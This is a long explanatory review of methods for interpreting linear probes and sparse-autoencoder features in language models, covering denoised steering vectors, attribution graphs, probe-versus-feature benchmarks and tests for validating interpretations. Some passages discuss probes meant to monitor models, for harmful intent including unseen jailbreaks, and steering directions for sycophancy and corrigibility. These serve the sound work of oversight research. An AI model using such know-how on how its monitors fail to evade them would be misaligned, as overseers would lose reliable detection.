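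They then multiply the activations of the top k features by a factor m between 10 and 100, decode the result, and add back the original reconstruction error. Finally, they train a linear probe or compute a difference of means on the modified hidden states. For the difference of means v, the whole procedure is equivalent to

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δᵢdᵢ

where the sum covers only the selected features. Nothing is removed from v, but with a large m the selected features dominate it.

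Zhao and colleagues tested the vectors by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 50 prompts per concept. The table shows how much each vector increased the share of outputs with the intended behaviour, in percentage points. "Myopic reward" means preferring a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one.

| Concept | Linear probe | Denoised | Difference of means | Denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
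| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

Denoising helped in all twelve comparisons, by 2 to 16 points, though with 50 prompts a 2-point gain is a single prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of k and five of m, the method's two extra settings, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best of many combinations.

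They also tried amplifying the features outside the top k instead. This generally made steering less successful, which supports the idea that those features are mostly noise. But in some cases it made little difference, which they suggest is because some relevant features were outside the top k.

The ranking is the most useful part of the method for interpretation. A denoised vector may still be hard to interpret, because k could be as high as 50,000. Denoising also changes the vector, so better steering doesn't show that the selected features explain the original probe's score.

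### Tracing the score back through earlier layers

All of these methods examine only the probe's own layer. They might show that a feature for insults accounts for most of a toxicity score, but not what caused that feature to activate. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, examines such earlier causes for the refusal direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, which traces a probe's score back to sparse features in earlier layers.

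The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that computes a block's output from a few active features. It uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. It then holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. With these fixed, each feature has a linear effect on everything downstream, and its direct contribution to the probe's score is

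fᵢ(dᵢ·g)

where g is the gradient of the score at the point where the feature writes to the residual stream. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to. If nothing lies between that point and the probe, g equals w, and we get the same contribution fᵢ(w·dᵢ) as before.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains how to compute these gradients. A single backward pass from the target gives the direct contribution of every earlier feature. Repeating this with each of those features as the new target produces an attribution graph that shows which features activated which others. The graph also has error nodes for the parts of each block's output that the transcoder does not reproduce.

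Researchers normally use the logit of the next token as the target. Palit and colleagues used the probe's score instead, and compared the probe's graph with the output's graph for the same prompts. They built difference-of-means probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and "reasoning". The "reasoning" probe contrasted questions that need several steps with questions that need a single fact. For each concept, they used the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply. On 50 prompts per concept, they then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the output's graph, or in both.

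The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the average probe score, followed by the percentage of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
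| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

For toxicity and sentiment, removing the probe-only features greatly reduced the scores but never changed the next token. Removing the output-only features changed the next token on 92% to 100% of prompts but left the scores almost unchanged.

The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed the token on a quarter of the prompts, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%. The reasoning result is hard to interpret because the probe gave all the test prompts negative scores, so removing features raised the average towards zero.

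Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts and produce output through separable mechanisms. The data support a more limited claim, that many features affect either the probe's score or the output but not both. The shared features mattered about as much for the toxicity score as the probe-only ones. Part of the separation comes from how they formed the groups, since a feature that strongly affects the output would normally be in the output's graph, and features in layers after the probe can't affect its score. The output-only groups were also larger. For toxicity, they had about 350 features, compared with 190 probe-only ones. Removing random groups of the same sizes would show how often the next token changes anyway.

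In the second model, Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-only features again never changed the next token, and removing the output-only features always did. The effects on the probe scores were less consistent. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10, but it moved the sentiment score further from zero, from −0.47 to 2.40, and had no measurable effect on the truthfulness score. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, barely better than guessing, and its graph had only about 11 features of its own, so there was little to explain.

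### What the traced features were

The features in the graphs provide information about the probes' training data. Two first-layer features explained much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, and each was present in about half the prompts. The toxicity probe therefore seems to depend heavily on particular words, although its training set paired toxic sentences with polite versions of the same content.

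The most informative sentiment feature was present in 87 of 100 prompts and about equally active on positive and negative reviews. It appears to detect film reviews, which made up the whole dataset. One reasoning feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the single-fact prompts. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may reflect the wording of the multi-step questions. Among the truthfulness features, one responded to place names and another to factual claims in the style of news reports. Each of these features is a reason to test the probe on data without the cue that the feature responds to.

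Such features explain much more of the score for some concepts than for others. Palit and colleagues predicted each prompt's score from which of 100 features were present. For toxicity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.86. For sentiment, the features explained only 8% of the variance in scores at the probe's best layer, and for reasoning they never explained more than 14%. Using the features' activations instead of just their presence might have improved the predictions. Even so, a few well-described features in a graph may account for very little of the probe's score.

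### What this implies for vocabulary projections

If many of the features that raise a probe's score have little effect on the next token, a vocabulary projection may reveal little about what the probe detects. For example, a model processing an insult in a harassment report can represent the toxicity while predicting a neutral word such as "removed". In such cases, feature contributions and top-scoring texts are more useful.

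The list should be more informative when the concept is closely related to what the model is about to output. In the experiment with true-or-false questions, the features that contributed most to the truth probe's score also influenced the answer most. The weaker separation for truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B is also consistent with this.

Toxicity and sentiment directions may still affect output despite the ablation results. Palit and colleagues checked only whether the most likely next token changed, so they would have missed smaller shifts in probability and any effect on later words. They also removed the features that produce a direction, whereas a vocabulary projection approximates adding the direction itself. A toxicity probe's projection could therefore be a readable list of insults even if, on most prompts, removing the features behind the probe's score doesn't change the most likely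 next token.

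## Supervised probes and unsupervised features compared

Features can help explain a probe, and can also replace it. To detect or steer sycophancy, someone can either label examples and fit a direction, or look for a sycophancy feature in an existing sparse autoencoder. If the feature worked as well as the probe, there would be little reason to train a direction and then struggle to interpret it.

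### Anthropic's case studies

Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on Claude 3 Sonnet for seven concepts. They chose features that steered the model as expected and could be found quickly with one or two example texts. They also built a difference-of-means direction for each concept from such examples, using the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each text. They then tuned the steering strength of each direction by hand.

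The directions for gender bias and agreement worked about as well as the features. The other five, for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine production, did not steer the model usefully. The researchers also could not interpret any of the directions they examined from its highest-scoring texts.

Templeton and colleagues picked concepts for which feature steering had worked, so the seven successes for features don't measure how often it works. Each direction came from only one positive and one negative text, too few to average out irrelevant differences in topic or sentence structure. Templeton and colleagues warn that their result applies only to this few-shot setting, and that with more examples other methods may steer as well as features or better.

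Even the few-shot directions could probably have been better with more negative examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples. Using many negatives, instead of the same number as positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers. The gain was only 0.012 when the same spam probes classified text messages. The study measured detection, so it doesn't show whether extra negatives make a direction easier to read or to steer with.

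### Accuracy on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared detection methods on a much larger scale, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. Their 113 datasets include questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the classes. The competing methods, which included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, worked directly on hidden states.

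With many autoencoders and settings to try, some feature probe will beat the baselines on almost any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data for each dataset, then recorded its AUC on the test set. They did this once with feature probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets when feature probes were included, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than without them.

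An ordinary probe should do well with that much data, so they also tried four harder conditions, in which a small set of meaningful features might have protected against overfitting:

- as few as two training examples
- classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- test inputs that differed from the training inputs, for example in language

Making feature probes available did not improve results on average in the first two conditions, although the procedure picked them for up to 40 datasets. Validation data would have been misleading in the other two conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression. The feature probe did no better than logistic regression when labels were flipped, and often did worse when inputs were changed.

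An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for feature probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. That study took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, while their own probes used only the last token. When they did the same on a random subset of their datasets, the share on which feature probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But only the feature probes could now use the whole text. To make the contest fairer, they added a baseline that could also do so:

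score = Σₜ αₜ(v·xₜ), where the weights αₜ are the softmax of q·xₜ

Here xₜ is the hidden state at token t, and the softmax turns the values q·xₜ into positive weights that add up to 1. With this baseline included, the share fell to 8.7%. The stronger baseline is harder to interpret because it has two directions that need separate explanations. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines how the tokens affect the score.

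It isn't surprising that features failed to improve accuracy, because an autoencoder's reconstruction of a hidden state contains less information than the state itself, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Features could have helped only by making the right pattern easier to learn from limited data, and on average they didn't help.

Better autoencoders might change this. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published in 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a larger improvement from an encoder that scores features by cosine similarity. On eight datasets, the average score of the best single feature rose from 0.667 to about 0.81. The biggest gains were in recognising languages and code, but the score still rose by about 9 points when those tasks were excluded. The new features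 were not noticeably easier to describe, since written descriptions predicted their activity about as well as they had for the old features.

### Artificial data with known features

When an autoencoder feature detects a concept poorly in a real model, we can't easily tell whether the autoencoder missed the concept or the model doesn't represent it that way. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this ambiguity by generating artificial hidden states from 16,384 features with known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each state is the sum of about 34 active features. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if a more general one, such as "dog", is active too.

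They trained autoencoders with only 4,096 features, fewer than the number of true features, because a real model probably also represents more concepts than its autoencoder has features. They matched each learned feature to the true feature with the most similar direction and counted any activation above zero as a detection. They scored the detections by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true occurrences that are detected). The best autoencoder design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes for the 4,096 most common true features reached 0.974.

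We would expect the probes to do better, since they were trained on the correct answers. The autoencoders' shortfall is more informative because every concept had a linear direction by construction. An autoencoder with too few features can lower its reconstruction error by merging concepts that often occur together, but the merged feature detects neither concept cleanly. Allowing more features to be active at once increased recall but reduced precision. Autoencoders that encode by matching pursuit reconstructed the data best, yet their features matched the true ones poorly. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

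The probes had an average AUC of 0.9999 but an F1 of 0.974. F1 is lower because most true features are rare. If a concept occurs in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, and a detector finds every occurrence but has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about half of its alarms will be false. This problem matters for a monitor, and comparisons that report only AUC on balanced classes can hide it.

Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so the size of the gap on artificial data may not carry over to real models. These F1 scores also do not show that the probes' weights, which are filters, point along the true feature directions.

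The gap also appears in image models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier on a small photograph dataset, against 0.897 and 0.752 for the best feature combinations from two types of autoencoder. The methods did not receive equal supervision, so this comparison is weaker than the one on artificial data.

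### AxBench

Finding a feature by its description requires no labelled examples, but it works much less well than it might seem. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, it used 72 replies that a language model had written to include the concept and 72 ordinary replies from the Gemma model itself. The test set also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

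They used each direction both to detect its concept and to steer the model towards it. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

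| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking or instructing a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |

The feature with the matching description had an AUC of only 0.695. Choosing a feature by its performance on the labelled texts raised the AUC to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe. In most cases the autoencoder must therefore have had a feature that detected the concept fairly well, but selecting by description picked a different one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns. To find a feature to compare with a probe, researchers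 should rank features by how well they separate labelled examples, and read the descriptions afterwards.

The word-counting classifier scored 0.914, almost as high as the best features. Many of the concepts were apparently easy to recognise from vocabulary alone, so AxBench may be of little use for judging how well a method detects something like deception, which has no characteristic words.

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than either kind of feature. We would expect this if its weights are a filter rather than an activation pattern, and the difference of means steered more than twice as well as the probe. Using labelled texts to choose a feature gave a much better detector but not a better steering vector. Instructing the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with any of these directions.

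Steering results for features have since improved. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, and they looked for features whose activity best predicted a tag. They removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best feature–tag pairs, and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair.

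On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 for this model in AxBench. They steered it less well than instructions did. Removing the filter for effects on output made only a modest difference, so a feature that detects a topic well often also controls it.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that the feature for any particular concept will. Their tags were also easier targets than AxBench's descriptions, since plain instructions scored higher on the tags too. They took the scores of most competing methods from AxBench, so we don't know how well the difference of means would have steered on their tags.

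### New languages and new jailbreaks

A feature with a convincing description can still fail on new kinds of input. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French.

They first suspected irrelevant features, because one of their probe's eight features responded to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant improved the AUC on French by just 0.024. They then translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The feature's description was accurate for English but too broad in general.

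Not all features are this narrow. Many features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the same concept in several languages, and even in images. An easy way to test whether a feature or probe responds to a concept across languages is to translate a few of its top-activating examples and see if it still activates.

A test on harmful requests gave a similar result for a concept that matters more in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained probes to tell whether a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted to cause harm. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

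The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. The best single feature did worse, and further training the autoencoder on chat data only partly closed the gap. Probes on five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well than the ordinary probe. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

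Features also helped the ordinary probe. Before the comparison, the researchers had used them to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end. Without this step, the ordinary probe might have learned the formatting and failed on new data. The researchers think they could have found the problem without features, given more time.

The result may have occurred because the autoencoder failed to learn a feature for harmful intent, or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many related concepts. In the second case, no one-line description of the probe can be right.

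*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a measurement that could help distinguish these cases. For a probe trained on an image model, it computes the cosine between the probe's direction and the closest vector that a small group of decoder directions can form, and compares this with the values for random directions and for real hidden states. A high value would mean that the group contains the probe's direction even if no single feature does. For a low value to be informative, the probe's direction should be a difference of means rather than classifier weights.

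### A feature that resisted wrong labels

Features can have an advantage over probes when the training labels are wrong. In the grammar dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. One feature that appeared to respond to ungrammatical text seemed at first to make many mistakes, but the sentences it flagged often contained errors.

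Kantamneni and colleagues trained an ordinary probe and a 128-feature probe on the original labels, then tested both probes and the single feature against the language models' verdicts. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was the most accurate, followed by the 128-feature probe, with the ordinary probe well behind. This makes sense because the labels were used only to select the feature and had no influence on what it responds to. The ordinary probe's thousands of weights were fitted to the labels, so it could learn the annotators' errors.

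Across all sentences, however, the three had about the same accuracy. If the single feature did better on the mislabelled quarter, it must have done worse on the other three-quarters. A gain of 30 points on the mislabelled sentences, for example, would mean a loss of about 10 points on the rest. Because the feature's errors differ from the probe's, sentences on which the two disagree are good candidates for relabelling.

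### Which is easier to read

Features have a practical advantage in that sites such as Neuronpedia already publish descriptions of them, but these descriptions can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, so it almost certainly responds to Italian things. A language model had described it as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors".

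Sometimes a feature's description seems accurate but its connection to the task is strange. The best single feature for recognising headlines from the Obama years responded to strings of numbers and had an AUC of 0.782. This suggests that the numbers in headlines changed in some way over time, and a probe trained on the same data may well rely on that change.

Features can also separate cues that a probe combines. Kantamneni and colleagues note that the top-scoring texts for an ordinary probe may show only its most important pattern, while a list of features can include weaker patterns that are independent of it. For example, if a probe has learned both topic and formatting, one feature might reveal the topic and another the formatting.

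### Concepts that nobody labelled

Anyone who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to label. Templeton and colleagues give two reasons why an autoencoder might be preferable. The first is that training one autoencoder produces millions of features, while each probe needs its own dataset. This argument is weaker now that language models can write the examples cheaply. Each generated text in AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so 144 of them cost less than one cent.

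Another reason to use a sparse autoencoder is that it may have features for concepts that nobody thought to label. For example, researchers first assumed that the Othello model represented stones as black or white, but it represents them as "mine" or "yours".

The wrong labels can hide a direction that the model has. Let m be 1 for a stone that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone, and suppose that the hidden state contains m·v for some direction v. A black stone then contributes +v when black is about to move and −v when white is. If both situations are equally common, the average contribution is zero for black stones and for white stones. The difference of means between "black" and "white" therefore does not recover v, even though the model represents whose stone it is.

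A more dangerous mistake would be to train the probe only on positions where black is about to move, because "black" and "mine" would then always label the same stones. We would find v but name it "black", and reading it that way would give the wrong answer for every stone when white was about to move.

Templeton and colleagues write that dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, "wouldn't have made this assumption". That is true, but it is an argument about the method, not an experimental result. The researchers who corrected the mistake thought of a better label and trained a linear probe on it. An autoencoder might have contained a feature for "my stone", but someone would still have had to recognise it from examples.

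Peng and colleagues use the same distinction to reconcile the good and bad results for features. Detection and steering start with a known concept, and simple supervised methods tend to work better for these tasks. Features are more useful when we are trying to find the concept, as when we want to learn which properties of a headline predict clicks. The answer might be "surprise", which everyone understands but nobody had thought to test.

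Interpreting a probe falls partly into each category. We know the label, but we don't know which cue the probe uses to predict it. The accuracy results therefore don't show whether features are useful for interpretation. For example, a feature that detects harmful intent poorly can still reveal that the harmful prompts end in brackets.

### The dispute over usefulness

Critics reply that researchers can make most of the same discoveries with simpler methods. An ordinary probe's top-scoring tokens would have revealed the punctuation cue in the dataset of AI-written text, and an ordinary probe also found mislabelled grammar examples. But Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed both problems through features, so we don't know whether researchers using only ordinary probes would have found them.

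Smith and colleagues nevertheless gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their reasons included their own results on harmful requests, similar failures by other groups, and known defects such as missing features. They still consider features useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and debugging datasets. In the comments on their post, a team member argued that a large gap between features and a linear probe suggests that the autoencoder hasn't found the right concepts.

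Another commenter on the post questioned that inference. A dataset of harmful requests reflects what its creators consider harmful, and the model may use a slightly different concept. A linear probe is trained to fit the creators' definition, while a feature may score lower because it represents the model's own concept. If so, the feature would be the better guide to the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested comparing how well each predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how well it predicts the dataset's labels.

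Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to treating these tests as comparisons between interpretability methods. In his view, a linear probe used only as a classifier, with no use made of its direction, is a baseline from outside interpretability. Its success would suggest that the task didn't need interpretability, whichever method it beat. He also doubted that even a perfect autoencoder would make such probes generalise much better. His objection seems right about what the accuracy results measure, but it doesn't help someone choosing between a probe and a feature for a monitor, where accuracy is the main concern.

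Marks sees more promise in correcting a classifier when no available data separates the intended concept from a misleading cue. He and his colleagues worked on biographies in which gender was such a cue. They examined the features a classifier relied on and removed those related to gender, without needing labelled examples that isolated gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he does not accept that this refutes the general argument.

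One reader asked whether the situation would arise in practice, since people can usually create the missing data with enough effort. They often can, as Devbunova did by rewriting user prompts in benchmark format. It is harder when a model might be reporting either what it believes or what it expects a human to believe, a case Marks also mentions. The two can be very difficult to tell apart using data alone, because labellers can only mark as correct what they themselves believe.

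## Checking an interpretation

Token lists, top-scoring texts and features can each suggest what a probe direction means, but any such meaning is a guess until someone tests it. The tests that take the least work reuse existing hidden states and labels. Retraining on other data or writing new texts takes more work, and steering usually takes the most because someone has to judge the outputs. It makes sense to run the tests in that order, since an interpretation that fails an early test may not need the later ones.

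### Random directions and shuffled labels

The first test is to repeat the whole interpretation on random directions and on probes trained with the same settings but shuffled labels, since neither can have the proposed meaning. Hollowell's random directions, for example, peaked on numerals and punctuation even more often than the emotion vectors did.

The judge should not know which token list comes from the real probe. Suppose we mix that list with 19 lists from shuffled-label probes and ask which fits "deception" best. If the real list fits no better than the others, the judge will pick it only 5% of the time. The description must not come from the list being judged, or the match is trivial. If we base the description on top-scoring texts, we can write it from half of them and show the judge the other half. An interpretation fails if the shuffled-label probes support it about as well as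 the real probe does.

Shuffling can be too easy a test. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks that solve physics equations, where the concepts vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed easily. The paper compares against untrained networks instead. Text has a similar problem when a probe scores single tokens but the labels apply to whole documents. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so we should shuffle the labels between documents, not between tokens.

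*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends comparison with untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. In the paper's own example, a BERT model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe on its hidden states still predicts sentiment better than chance. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. If a probe on an untrained network does as well as ours and has similar top-scoring texts, we have no evidence that our probe uses anything the model learned. This control doesn't help with token lists, because an untrained unembedding matrix is random too.

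None of these comparisons can detect a confound. The probe that learned punctuation instead of AI authorship would easily have outperformed the random-direction and shuffled-label baselines, because punctuation predicted the label.

### Retraining on other data

Retraining a probe on different data is more informative than retraining it with a different random seed. A new seed often changes little for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because the problem has a single best solution. The training procedure matters more without a penalty. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained unpenalised probes for 148 kinds of object on an image model, and every probe separated its training images perfectly. When the separation is perfect, the weights can grow without limit, and different optimisers reach different directions.

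Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much data a stable direction needs. For each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, such as preferring a small immediate reward, Braun computed a difference-of-means vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The true stability is somewhat lower, because the 150 pairs were among the 500.

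A stable direction can still depend on the format of the data. Braun also built vectors for each behaviour with seven prompt formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Across formats, vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. With instructions and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough to exceed 0.95 for most behaviours, presumably because similar instructions contributed to every difference. So two halves of one dataset may agree closely only because the dataset is repetitive.

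We should retrain the probe on data from a different source, with a different format and different topics, then compare the old and new activation patterns and repeat the interpretation. If the new probe is equally accurate but its token list and top texts support a different interpretation, the first interpretation describes the first dataset rather than the concept.

### What accuracy concealed in *Probing the Probes*

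Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept that appears in none of its training images. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as horses, and collected 50 horse-free images that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe with those images as the positive class. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probe detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

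The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on correlated features such as pasture. The experiment does show that accuracy is weak evidence for an interpretation, but the similarity of 0.62 between the two probes is partly a result of the experiment's design. The ordinary probe gave all the false positives high scores and all its own training negatives low ones, so its direction already separated the two groups perfectly, which was the second probe's task. Any probe trained on that task would resemble the ordinary probe, whatever features the ordinary probe had learned.

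Their other measurements are better evidence. To measure "hard accuracy", they replaced the background of each test image with a random one that didn't contain the concept. They also computed how much of the positive evidence for the concept came from the part of the image the object occupied.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Positive evidence from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
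| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the two usual kinds of probe lost most of their advantage over chance when the background changed. Some of the loss may have come from the edited images looking unnatural. But the probe trained on outlines lost only four points, which suggests that the objects were still detectable. Ranking the three probes by ordinary accuracy would have put them in the wrong order.

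The third measure is robustness to changes that leave the concept intact, such as flipping the image. If Δx is the resulting change in the hidden state, the measure is

R = 1 − average of |cos(v, Δx)|

Almost all the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because in a space with many dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any change. It is more useful to compare how far the score moves when we paraphrase a text with how far it moves when we change the concept.

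Top-scoring images were also less effective than other visualisations at showing what the probes relied on. The top images for "car" showed cars with roads and buildings, which would look right to a reader expecting cars. Maps of each image region's contribution showed that the "building" probe relied on the upper corners, possibly to detect sky. The equivalent for text is to shade the high-scoring tokens throughout a passage, as Hollowell did.

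### Texts that separate rival interpretations

If a probe might detect either deception or formal language, we need texts in which the two vary independently. Suppose the training set contrasted formal deceptive texts with informal honest ones, and we write new texts of all four kinds. The average scores might be:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Honest | 1.9 | 0.2 |

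The probe separates the two kinds of text from the training set well, with a score gap of 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9. But most of this gap comes from formality, which raises the score by 1.7 when deception is held fixed. Deception raises it by only 0.2 when formality is held fixed. This result would refute "deception" as the direction's main meaning. We should write down the predicted pattern before scoring the texts, and have someone else check that the deceptive texts are deceptive.

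Sometimes the rival explanation is that the hidden state only reflects the prompt's content. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged hidden states over a few requests for each software tool, such as a weather service, and predicted the tool for a new request from the most similar average. The accuracy of these predictions doesn't show that the model had already chosen a tool, because a separate text encoder that saw only the request predicted the correct tool about as well.

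To separate the two explanations, they reordered the list of tools in the prompt, which sometimes changed the model's choice although the request stayed the same. They then checked whether the last-layer reading matched the choice made under the same order or under the other one. For Gemma 3 4B, it matched the same-order choice 172 times and the other-order choice 75 times, so the hidden state contained information about the choice itself. For Qwen 3 4B, it matched each 76 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 92 and 80, and this difference did not pass the test they had fixed in advance. The same interpretation of the same kind of vector is therefore supported in Gemma but not in the other two models.

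### Steering and removing the direction

An intervention tests a claim about what the direction does to the model. We can add multiples of v to the hidden states, or remove the direction by replacing each state x with x − (v̂·x)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. We should use the activation pattern or difference of means for v, and predict the change in the output beforehand. If random vectors of the same length change the output in the predicted way just as often, the claim about output fails, though the probe may still detect the concept.

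In the tool study, steering from one tool towards another succeeded on 56–78% of pairs across eight models, while random vectors switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that large random vectors reduced the variety of words in a model's output by about a third. Common checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, also missed some outputs with only a third of the normal variety, so we need to read samples of the steered text.

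### Why a correct interpretation can fail under intervention

The model may represent a concept without using it for the output we measure, as Concept-Targeted Attribution suggested for toxicity. Other parts of the model may also compensate when we remove one direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in a small Qwen model. Suppressing any one left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled some of them with placeholders. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the hidden states equally.

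The strength of the intervention also matters. One feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top-activating texts. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such disclaimers. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Someone who tried only the highest strength might have rejected a label that described the activating texts well. It is unclear how often this happens. A search through 50 features found no other coherent switch of this kind, partly because strong steering had already degraded the text.

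Braun's thesis shows how much an average effect can hide. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but it made that answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would steer reliably:

- how closely the difference for each training pair, δᵢ, points along the average difference v, measured as the mean of cos(δᵢ, v)
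- how far apart the two classes are along v, relative to their spread

Both take seconds to compute, so they are worth computing before steering. If the individual differences point in many directions, v is an average of dissimilar vectors, and a failure to steer is only weak evidence that the model does not represent the behaviour. Braun concludes that one fixed direction is too simple for many behaviours. All the results come from one model and one layer.

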